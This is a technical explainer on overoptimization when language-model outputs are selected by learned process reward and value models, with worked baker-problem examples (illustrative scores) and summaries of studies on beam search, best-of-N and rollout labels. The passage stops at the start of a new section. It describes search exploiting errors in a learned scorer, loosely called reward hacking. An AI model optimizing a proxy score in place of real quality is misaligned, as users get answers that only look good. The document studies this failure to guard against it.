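# Overoptimization in tree search and reward-guided decoding with learned process reward and value models

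## Searching for an answer with a learned scorer

Scorer-guided search is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model proposes several answers, or several ways to continue one answer. A second, learned model scores each one, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones. Because the second model only approximates what the user wants, a search that looks at enough candidates will eventually find some that are scored far too highly, and it will keep them because of those scores. *Overoptimization* means selecting so hard on a learned score that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

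### The policy and its scorers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then the program draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In the search literature, this model is called the *policy* or base model, and the text from the prompt up to the current token or step is called a *prefix*.

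Much of the research concerns reasoning problems, where a step is a handier unit than a token. What counts as a step is largely a matter of formatting. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their policy to put each step on a new line, so that a line break ends the step. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, cut the text by fixed rules instead. With a small mathematics model, this gave an average of 8.4 steps per solution on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

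P(answer | question) = P(step 1 | question) × P(step 2 | question, step 1) × …

Each factor depends on the steps before it, so whatever picks the first step also changes what the policy is likely to write next.

Suppose a baker bakes 5 trays of 12 rolls and sells all but 8 of them at 2 dollars each. How much money does the baker take in? The baker has 60 rolls, sells 52 and takes in 104 dollars.

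A *scorer* is any learned model that gives a number to a prefix or a finished answer. An *outcome reward model* estimates the chance that a finished answer, such as a complete solution to the baker's problem, is correct. Lightman and colleagues took most of the training labels for theirs from an automatic check of the final answer, so a solution that reaches 104 through bad reasoning counts as correct.

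A *process reward model* (PRM) judges each reasoning step. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied together each step's probability of being correct, which gives the probability that every step is correct. A solution with three steps at 0.9 each scores about 0.73.

A *value model* predicts the eventual reward if the policy continues from a given prefix. For a right-or-wrong problem, this is the share of continuations that would end in the correct answer. Suppose the policy opens with "We need the money from the rolls that were sold." A good PRM scores this line near 1 because nothing in it is false, but the line makes no progress. If the policy reaches the correct answer, 104, in six out of ten continuations, the value is 0.6, which may be no higher than it was before the first line. Fadeeva and colleagues cite similar steps, which restate the problem or list its constraints,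 as their reason for using a step scorer and a value model together.

Authors do not use the names "process reward model" (PRM) and "value model" consistently. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) call their scorer a PRM, but they trained it on how often the policy's own continuations succeed, and they describe its outputs as value estimates. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) makes the same observation about Math-Shepherd, an early method for labelling steps automatically. Whether a scorer is a reward model or a value model depends on what its training labels measure.

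### One selection or many

The simplest use of a scorer is *best-of-N*, which samples N finished answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 4, the baker's problem might go as follows (the scores here and below are made up).

| Working | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 8 = 52; 52 × 2 = 104 | 104 | 0.81 |
| 5 × 12 = 60; 60 × 2 = 120 | 120 | 0.74 |
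| 5 × 12 = 60; 60 + 8 = 68; 68 × 2 = 136 | 136 | 0.30 |
| 5 × 12 = 50; 50 − 8 = 42; 42 × 2 = 84 | 84 | 0.12 |

The program returns 104. If the scorer had rated the second answer a tenth higher, the program would have returned 120. The scorer can do harm here only by choosing badly among the four answers, because it had no influence on how the policy wrote them.

Now let the scorer choose after every step. The program keeps two prefixes per round (the *beam width*) out of four that it scores (the *candidate pool*). The policy writes four opening steps:

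- "We need the money from the rolls that were sold" scores 0.96.
- "5 × 12 = 60 rolls" scores 0.94.
- "One tray brings in 24 dollars" scores 0.91.
- "5 + 12 = 17 rolls" scores 0.05.

The program keeps the top two and drops the line about the tray, though it was a good start. The policy then writes two continuations of each remaining prefix. For each prefix, one continuation subtracts the 8 unsold rolls (scores of 0.88 and 0.87), and the other leaves out this step and concludes that the baker takes in 120 dollars (scores of 0.91 and 0.90). The program keeps the two highest-scoring continuations, which discards the correct answer of 104 dollars. Even a flawless scorer at the end could only choose between two copies of the same wrong answer, whereas best-of-N would have completed the correct solutions and kept them available.

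That risk can be worth taking because searching step by step can find a right answer more often. Suppose the policy finds the right step only one time in four, at each of three steps. A finished answer is then right one time in 64, and four independent answers include a right one about 6% of the time. A search that writes four candidates per step and always recognises a right one gets through all three steps about 32% of the time, for the same twelve written steps. The whole gain depends on the scorer recognising right steps. The number of selections also grows with the length of the answer. Snell and colleagues allowed their step-level search up to 40 rounds. Reward-guided decoding can use the scorer at every token. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists it alongside best-of-N as a way to use rewards without retraining.

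### Present uses

Since 2024, the main way to spend extra computation on a hard question has become having a model write a long chain of thought on its own. Developers train models such as DeepSeek-R1 to do this by reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this as single-trajectory scaling, in which all the extra computation goes into one text. The model has no alternative prefix to fall back on, so it can recover from an early mistake only by correcting it later in the same text.

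Scorer-guided search is still used, but in narrower roles. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find two main uses for Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spreads computation over a tree of prefixes. It improves answers at inference time, and it produces good solutions for training policies and scorers. They recommend tree search where a program can check the final result, as with numerical answers or unit tests. They advise against it on easy problems, where scoring would use most of the computation, and where the scorer tracks correctness only weakly.

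PRMs are used more widely than tree search. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe their use in reranking finished answers, steering search and supplying step-by-step rewards in reinforcement learning, with applications from mathematics and code to medicine. They are also increasingly used for agents, which are models that act through software tools over many turns. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that a single reward at the end of a long task is too sparse to guide a search, and it tests step-level scorers for agents. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) covers scorers that rank whole recorded runs, including tool results, in best-of-N. In robotics, *ParallelWorld* (2026) reviews systems that sample several possible actions and use a learned verifier to choose one before the robot moves. Some scorers now also reason at length. *Inducing Process Supervision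 from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a scorer to think through a solution's steps before it gives a verdict.

### Coverage, accuracy and the search budget

Coverage and accuracy measure how well each of these methods performs. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which the method produces at least one correct answer. *Accuracy* is the share for which the single answer it returns is correct. The two would be equal if the method always returned a correct answer when it had produced one.

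Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, can be much higher than the accuracy of the selected answers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but accuracy with the best of their selection methods, which included majority voting and reward models, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. When a proof checker or a test suite can select the answer, extra coverage translates directly into extra accuracy.

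Best-of-N never loses coverage as N grows, because it keeps every answer until the final choice. Step-level search has no such guarantee, because it discards partial answers along the way. In the baker's problem, the four independent answers included the correct solution, but the answers from step-level search did not. A bad intermediate choice can lower coverage, while a bad final choice lowers only accuracy, so readers can't tell the two errors apart when a paper reports accuracy alone.

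The *search budget* is the computation spent on one problem, and a budget figure means little without its unit. Snell and colleagues count sampled answers. Their budget is N, which is the number of answers in best-of-N and the number of candidates per step in their beam search. When the policy writes k steps ahead before a candidate is scored, they count the budget as N × (k + 1). With k = 3, a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates per step.

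A count of answers or generated tokens also leaves out the scorer. Wei and colleagues propose reporting policy, scoring and verification costs separately, along with elapsed time, and they approximate the total as

cost ≈ 2 × (policy parameters × policy tokens) + 2 × (scorer parameters × scorer tokens) + verification cost.

Fadeeva and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of tokens their policy generates. In their main experiments, the policy has 1.5 billion parameters and each of the two scorers is built on a 7-billion-parameter model. By the formula above, reading a token with one scorer takes between four and five times as much compute as generating it, so a method can generate few tokens and still use a lot of compute. Hariri and colleagues object more generally to treating a single "budget" as common to all methods, and ask that resource use measured in incompatible units be kept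 separate.

### Overoptimization in best-of-N

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then ran best-of-N against the proxies and recorded the gold scores of the selected answers. The gold score first rose with N and later fell. They expressed the strength of selection as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-N this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). They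 chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed it in an experiment up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. They left beam search for future work.

How much selection a scorer can withstand depends on its training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt, while varying the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew in line with √(log M), which is slow, since √(log M) increases by only about 40% across that 500-fold range. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because log M fits almost as well for the smallest proxy.

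### Three findings that share a name

Papers on search use "overoptimization", "reward hacking" and "inverse scaling" for results that differ in what they compare.

In some cases, true quality falls when the same method is given a larger search budget, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Snell and colleagues saw this in beam search on their easier problems, where accuracy dropped as they raised the budget towards 256 answers. If the learned score was still rising while quality fell, this is overoptimization in the full sense, and searching less may be enough to fix it.

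Search can also fall behind reranking or plain sampling at the same budget, even though both methods may still be improving. Over all problems combined, Snell and colleagues' beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but often trailed it at large ones. They favour the explanation that the search exploited the scorer, but a search can also lose because it spends its budget on lookahead or because its surviving prefixes have become nearly identical. Many studies could not have detected such a lag. For example, Wei and colleagues cite gains of 10–40% for tree search in mathematics and programming, but the comparison is with greedy decoding, which generates a single answer from the likeliest tokens, so best-of-N might have done as well with the same budget.

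Finally, the score may simply rise faster than true quality. Some of this is unavoidable. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. Stronger selection still helps in this model, however far it goes, so a widening gap between score and quality is no proof that a search has gone too far. It does make the winning score useless as an estimate of how good the answer is. To explain the actual decline in their gold scores, Gao and colleagues needed something beyond this kind of noise, and they attributed most of it to proxies failing on answers unlike those in their training data.

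## Why selecting at every step amplifies scoring errors

A candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. Even if each candidate's error averages zero, the winner's score is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to come first when its error is positive. If the candidates are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the top score exceeds the winner's true quality by an average of about 1.03σ with 4 candidates, 1.77σ with 16, and 2.34σ with 64.

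Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Geneticists encounter it when they test many variants and pick out the strongest associations, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* compares ways to correct for it. Best-of-N introduces this bias once, while a step-level search introduces it in every round. Two groups of researchers formalized this observation in theorems in 2026. The risk they describe is real, but neither set of theorems alone shows that a larger search gives worse answers.

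### A limit on the candidate pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a single round of step-level beam search. Their pool holds n candidates. One is correct, and its true quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by a gap Δ. Every score carries an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets one draw of this error, while the best wrong candidate gets the largest of n − 1 draws. Its score therefore exceeds its quality by about

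σ√(2 log(n − 1)).

By their criterion, search is worthwhile as long as this bonus is smaller than Δ. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

In their version of beam search, each of k prefixes gets k continuations. A beam width of k therefore produces k² candidates, and the largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
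|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because the limit grows exponentially in (Δ/σ)², a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search. Dalal and colleagues conclude that improving the scorer is a better use of effort than widening the beam.

The square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. For 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, while the true average is 1.74σ. With the exact bonus, the break-even pool at Δ/σ = 2 is about 28 candidates instead of 8. The break-even formula also ignores that a beam keeps several prefixes and drops a correct one only when at least k wrong ones outscore it. Dalal and colleagues note this second simplification and describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe beam width. A pool larger than n̂ may therefore still help, and the formula doesn't show where harm begins.

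n̂ is the pool size at which the highest wrong score equals the correct candidate's score on average, and accuracy doesn't drop abruptly there. With Δ/σ = 2 and a pool of 100, twelve times n̂, the correct candidate still scores highest about 32% of the time, whereas a random pick would be correct 1% of the time.

### Perplexity and a PRM on MR-BEN

Dalal and colleagues tested their account on MR-BEN, a benchmark of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They ran beam search with three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at widths from 1 to 4. At width 1, the policy writes one step at a time without any selection. For the wider beams, they compared a PRM trained with the Math-Shepherd method against a scorer based on perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the policy. Lower perplexity gets a higher score. The table gives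 accuracy in percent.

| Policy | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

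With the PRM, all three policies did best at width 4. Mistral's score dipped at width 3 and then recovered, but its standard errors at those widths were above 3 points. So the experiment showed no sustained decline under PRM guidance, and it doesn't show at what width one would begin. Testing larger widths would have taken a lot of compute, since one subject with one random seed took about a week on one A100 GPU at width 4.

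With perplexity, wider beams never helped by more than 0.1 points, and Llama and Mistral lost 5.4 and 3.9 points by width 4. The standard errors were 3.4 and 2.7 points, so these falls are suggestive at best. They also support the formula only weakly, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer. They inferred a limit of about two candidates for perplexity from the same flat and falling curves that the limit is supposed to explain. Similar results would be expected under any theory on which perplexity is a poor guide to reasoning.

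Dalal and colleagues also examined individual selections in high-school biology, using Mistral and perplexity. In 25 questions that single sampling got right and the width-4 beam got wrong, the beam's wrong answer consistently had the better score. A beam picks high-scoring text whether or not it is right, and the sample left out the questions where the beam succeeded, so this result is less informative than it seems. More usefully, they found that the two best scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. In one case, a wrong path beat the correct one by 0.009. They suggest checking such margins in a small trial run, which needs no answer key. A small margin is only a warning sign, because two equally good steps would also have similar scores.

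### Risk that multiplies with depth

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, follow the search over many steps. They divide each candidate pool into viable prefixes, from which a correct final answer is still reachable, and non-viable ones. Their model of the scorer adds a systematic bias to the true value of a prefix, and then an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. They begin with a search that keeps only the top-scored prefix. If the pool holds V viable and W non-viable prefixes, the chance that a non-viable one wins is at least

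Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^W].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The bound holds for any cutoff λ, and the best choice of λ makes it strongest. Γ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before random errors are added. The first factor is the probability that every viable prefix has an error below λ. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable prefix has an error above λ + Γ. When both happen, a non-viable prefix must score highest.

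Suppose the pool has 16 candidates and every viable prefix leads by 2σ. With one viable prefix, the chance of losing it is at least 20% by the bound and 41% by direct calculation. With four, the chance of losing all four is at least 2% by the bound and actually 6%. A weak policy therefore increases the risk both by supplying fewer viable candidates and by supplying more non-viable ones that might score highest by chance.

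A wider beam reduces the risk, because the search loses all the viable prefixes only if higher-scoring non-viable ones fill the beam. Keeping four of the 16 candidates lowers the chance of losing the only viable prefix from 41% to 11%.

Joo and Klabjan then add the chance that the policy proposes no viable continuation at all. If each proposal is viable with probability p, this is (1 − p)^n for n candidates. At p = 10% it is 66% with 4 candidates and 19% with 16, which is the main reason to sample more. Finally they multiply over depth. If the chance of failure at step t is at least δₜ, whatever came before, then

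P(still viable after T steps) ≤ (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T).

A 2% risk per step leaves at most 67% of searches viable after 20 steps, and a 5% risk leaves at most 36%.

The multiplication depends on failure being permanent. Taken literally, the definition makes almost every prefix viable, because a policy could always correct its mistake and reach the right answer. The theorem is useful only if "non-viable" means that recovery is very unlikely, which is a matter of degree and depends on the policy.

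In their own experiments, Joo and Klabjan tested a step-level search that keeps the top quarter of its candidates by PRM score. Accuracy rose rather than fell when they raised the budget from 16 to 64 candidates, in all eight combinations of two small policies and four mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the search's accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, nearly catching up with best-of-N, which rose from 75.2% to 76.8%. Half of the combinations used AIME competition sets of only 30 problems, so those results are noisy. Joo and Klabjan's proposed remedy, maximin search, keeps prefixes that score highly and differ from one another.

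### When a larger pool cannot hurt

Dalal and colleagues hold the number of correct candidates at one as the pool grows. Sampling more steps from a policy normally produces more correct ones too, which changes the result.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact expression for the accuracy of picking the top-scoring candidate when candidates are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The *precision* at a given score is the share of candidates with that score that are correct. The accuracy of the selected candidate is the average precision at the highest score in the pool. Drawing more candidates can raise the highest score but cannot lower it, so accuracy can fall with pool size only if, somewhere along the scale, a higher score means a lower chance of being correct.

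Equal normal errors rule that out. A result known as Tweedie's formula, which the winner's-curse review uses to correct inflated effect sizes, gives the expected quality of a candidate with score s:

E(quality | s) = s + σ² × (d/ds) log p(s),

where p(s) is the overall distribution of scores. Differentiating once more shows that expected quality changes with the score at the rate Var(quality | s)/σ². A variance can't be negative, so expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality among the candidates. It follows that the expected quality of the top-scored candidate never falls as the pool grows.

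The next table compares the two assumptions at Δ = 2σ. Each entry is the chance that the top-scored candidate is correct.

| Candidates | Exactly one is correct | Each is correct with probability 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 52% |
| 16 | 59% | 69% |
| 100 | 32% | 95% |

The scorer is equally noisy in both columns. In the right-hand column, the winner keeps improving, but by less than its score does, as in Gao and colleagues' example with normal noise.

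The argument applies to one round of selection, but it extends to a whole search in simple cases, such as when all viable prefixes are equally good and mistakes are final. The chance that the search succeeds is then the product of the chances of success in each round, none of which falls as the pool grows. In general, "quality" has to mean the chance that the rest of the search will succeed from a prefix, and a scorer's errors in estimating that chance may be far from normally distributed.

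A test by Joo and Klabjan is consistent with this account. They added independent normal noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 reduced the accuracy of ordinary step-level search by 12.7% relative to its noise-free level, and noise three times as large reduced it by 16.9%. The loss would level off like this if independent noise gradually turned selection into a random choice among the policy's own proposals, which is no worse than ordinary sampling. So if the losses with perplexity on MR-BEN are real, independent noise of equal size can't be the cause, and perplexity must sometimes rank worse steps above better ones for a systematic reason.

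### Errors that make quality fall

A larger pool does real harm only if bad candidates make up a larger share of those near the top of the scale. This can happen even when scoring errors are normally distributed with mean zero, if the errors are larger on bad candidates. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, with scores centred on 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong ones have scores centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A candidate that scores 3 then has a 79% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 34% at a score of 5 and to 6% at a score of 6. The winner in a small pool will usually score near 3, but in a very large pool it will usually be a wrong candidate with a huge error.

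In a simpler case, the scorer always overrates one rare kind of step. Suppose 90% of proposed steps are correct, 9% are plainly wrong and 1% are traps, which are wrong steps that outscore everything else. The scorer always ranks correct steps above plainly wrong ones. The search keeps one prefix per round, the answer takes 20 steps, and no mistake can be undone. With n candidates per step, the search takes a correct step when the candidates include at least one correct step and no traps, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ.

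| Candidates per step | Trapped at some point | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 57% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 16 | 96% | 4% |

Adding a second candidate removes most ordinary mistakes and raises success from 12% to 57%. After that, little is left to gain, and each extra candidate mainly adds another chance of drawing a trap. At 16 candidates the search does worse than the policy alone, even though the scorer ranks 99% of all proposed steps perfectly, so a scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how large a search it can support.

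Best-of-16 could have the same problem. Sixteen answers of 20 steps contain 320 sampled steps, just as the search does. If the final scorer rated any answer with a trap above those without one, best-of-16 would also return a trapped answer 96% of the time. But the final scorer scores the whole answer, including the steps that follow the trap, so the error may be easier to detect.

Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high score then almost always comes from one huge error and is weak evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of candidates above a score threshold returns to the average over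 all candidates as the threshold rises. If moderate selection helps at first, quality rises with the search budget and then falls back to its starting level. If the tails are sufficiently light and quality has no upper limit, the same kind of selection raises average quality without bound.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, produced roughly normally distributed scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. This makes heavy tails less likely for scorers of that kind, but Kwa and colleagues did not test step-level scorers. Many PRMs also output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. If many steps tie for such a PRM's highest score, Iyengar's result implies that, as the pool grows, accuracy approaches the share of those tied steps that are correct.

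Correlated scoring errors can make a pool with many correct candidates behave as though it held only one. A scorer normally gives identical text an identical score, so twelve copies of the same correct step share one error and are no more likely to win than a single copy. If the policy's mistakes are more varied, each new mistake gets its own scoring error and so another chance to outscore the correct step. Accuracy then follows the falling column of the earlier table as the pool grows. Iyengar's formula does not cover this case, and Iyengar warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers may bias its predictions, especially for large samples. The effect would reverse if the policy kept repeating one mistake and found many different correct steps.

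Some evidence suggests that scoring errors are tied to particular answers rather than varying randomly each time an answer is scored. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 misled at least six out of eight language-model judges. Another judge, or the same one asked again, would often repeat the error.

Small trials may not reveal any of this, because the outcome at large budgets depends on the highest scores, and a small sample contains few of them. Iyengar tried to forecast the accuracy of top-score selection for software agents from a few runs per task. The forecast was 5 points too high when it used the observed upper tail of the scores, and 7 points too low when it used a normal tail instead.

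### How far selection can move the policy

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of best-of-N using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also shows how much stronger repeated selection can be. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, is only an upper limit. If a policy has two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula keeps growing with N. For a search that repeatedly selects the best of N candidate blocks of text and continues from it, Beirami and colleagues prove that the upper limit is the same expression multiplied by the average number of blocks in the response.

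Choosing the best of 16 whole answers and choosing the best of 16 candidates at each of 10 steps both generate the equivalent of 16 answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which proposed this kind of blockwise selection, likewise reports throughput similar to that of best-of-K for the same K. However, the step-level search requires scoring 160 partial answers instead of 16 finished ones. Its KL divergence from the policy can reach 18.4 nats, compared with at most log 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, for best-of-16 on whole answers. Whole-answer selection would need about 250 million answers to have a limit that high.

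Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was under the policy, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance appears less than once in 60,000 attempts. Choosing the best of 16 at each of ten steps raises the maximum factor to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. If a scorer gives slightly stranger text higher scores at every step, the search can reach answers that the policy would almost never generate. Token-level guidance can intervene hundreds of times in one answer, so small errors have even more chances to compound.

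A search has to move away from the policy to improve on it, so distance from the policy is not harmful in itself. In the earlier three-step example, where one in 64 of the policy's answers is correct, any method that always returns a correct answer has moved at least log 64, or 4.16 nats, which is more than best-of-16 can move. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), as the number of candidates per block went from 2 to 16, the limit on divergence rose from 2.9 to 27.7 nats and the reward on the worst-served objective rose from 0.68 to 1.27. There is no sign in these figures that the extra distance did damage, although a higher measured reward does not prove that the answers were better.

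Keeping a policy close to the original doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, by producing enormously overrated answers slightly more often.

When the scorer is accurate, frequent selection can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows this in a simplified model where an answer consists of m independent symbols and its reward is the average of their individual rewards. Nearly all long answers drawn at random have close to average reward, so the number of samples needed to find one that beats the average by ε grows exponentially with mε². If the program selects each symbol separately, the number of candidates it needs does not depend on the answer's length.

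Suppose each symbol is good with probability one half, and the aim is a 100-symbol answer with at least 90 good symbols. Selecting each symbol from four candidates makes 94% of them good on average, while selecting among whole answers would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ samples for an even chance of success. The paper notes that in real language, symbols are not independent and their rewards do not simply add up. The value of a step in a real solution depends on what the policy does next, so a scorer that evaluates the step early has to predict the rest of the solution.

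## Why learned scorers misjudge partial answers

A scorer can predict the rest of a solution only if its training labels carry information about what comes later, and many labels don't. Developers get labels by asking people to judge each step, by having a model finish the solution several times and counting the successes, or by marking every prefix right or wrong according to the final answer. Zheng and colleagues also describe mixtures, such as asking people only about steps where the automatic signal is uncertain. Each method trains the scorer to predict a different quantity, but a search uses the scores the same way whatever they measure.

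### Steps judged by people

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected to train their PRM. It has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and if it made progress towards the solution. They marked it neutral if it met the other conditions but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution.

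A scorer trained on these labels learns to predict how likely a careful reader is to accept a step, given the steps before it. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive, so a line of reasoning that makes no progress can score as well as one that solves the problem.

The first phase of their data collection shows how this can stall a search. Labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. The labellers were more reliable than any learned scorer of the time, so better judgement of correctness would not have solved the problem.

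### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with *rollouts*, which are continuations from a prefix to a final answer. A model called the completer writes N rollouts from each step, and a program compares their answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of correct rollouts. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout is correct and 0 otherwise. If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability p, the average labels are

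soft label = p

hard label = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels with N = 8, so a prefix with a 10% chance of success gets a positive label 57% of the time, and one with a 30% chance gets one 94% of the time. As N grows, the hard label comes to measure only whether the completer can succeed at all.

Suppose the policy starts the baker's problem with "5 × 12 = 50 rolls", and the completer generates eight rollouts. Four continue as if the product were 60 and reach 104. A fifth makes a second error, 50 − 8 = 52, which cancels the first, and also reaches 104. The other three reach 84. Five of the eight rollouts reach the correct answer, so the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.63 and a hard label of 1.

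Suppose the policy starts with "Selling every roll would bring in 120 dollars." This is true, and the policy only has to subtract 16 dollars for the unsold rolls. But six of the eight rollouts leave out the subtraction, so the soft label is 0.25. A scorer that has learned soft labels perfectly will score the wrong step higher than this one.

Preferring the wrong start is sensible if the same policy will finish the answer, because that start leads to 104 more often. It becomes an error if the reasoning itself matters, or if the policy behaves differently from the completer. Wang and colleagues labelled steps with a 7-billion-parameter completer and used the scorer on answers from models of up to 70 billion parameters. A very strong completer is also a problem. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that it can succeed from almost any prefix, so its success rate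 hardly distinguishes a useful step from one that restates the question.

Wang and colleagues manually checked 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to see how well rollout labels track correctness. With four rollouts per step, hard labels agreed with the human verdict 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they added rollouts, which they attributed to false positives, since a wrong step is more likely to have one lucky continuation when there are more attempts. In software testing, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar error rate, with reviewers correcting 46 of 450 rollout-based labels.

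Average error rates can hide where the errors fall. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of question-answering systems that search for documents, then had a stronger model audit the labels. The two models' agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 0.12 is a rough estimate because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but it matters because a step-level search spends most of its time scoring intermediate reasoning.

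### Labels copied from the final answer

Yu, Gao and Wang showed in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) that a scorer can learn values without rollouts. They sample whole solutions, check the final answers, and give every prefix the label of its solution. Even a prefix with a mistake in it gets a 1 if the final answer is correct.

The errors average out. Suppose a prefix appears in n training solutions, m of which end correctly. The squared error for a score v is

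m(1 − v)² + (n − m)v²,

which is smallest at v = m/n. The scorer therefore learns the policy's chance of success from that prefix, which is also what soft rollout labels estimate.

Most long prefixes appear only once in the training data, so each has a single label of 0 or 1. If the true chance of success is 0.5, that label has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the average of eight rollouts. The scorer has to compensate for this noise by generalising from similar prefixes, and an unusual prefix may have none.

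Even so, the method can work well. In Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. A search using Yu and colleagues' value model and 20 candidates per step solved 78.7% of these puzzles, compared with 11.7% for a majority vote over 100 solutions. Voting uses no scorer, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of scoring.

Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome reward model in almost the same way, to predict at every token whether the final answer would be judged correct. They used only its last prediction, but if Yu and colleagues are right, its earlier predictions estimate the value of partial answers.

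### Correct, likely to succeed, or still possible

The baker's problem shows how far apart three possible targets for a scorer can be.

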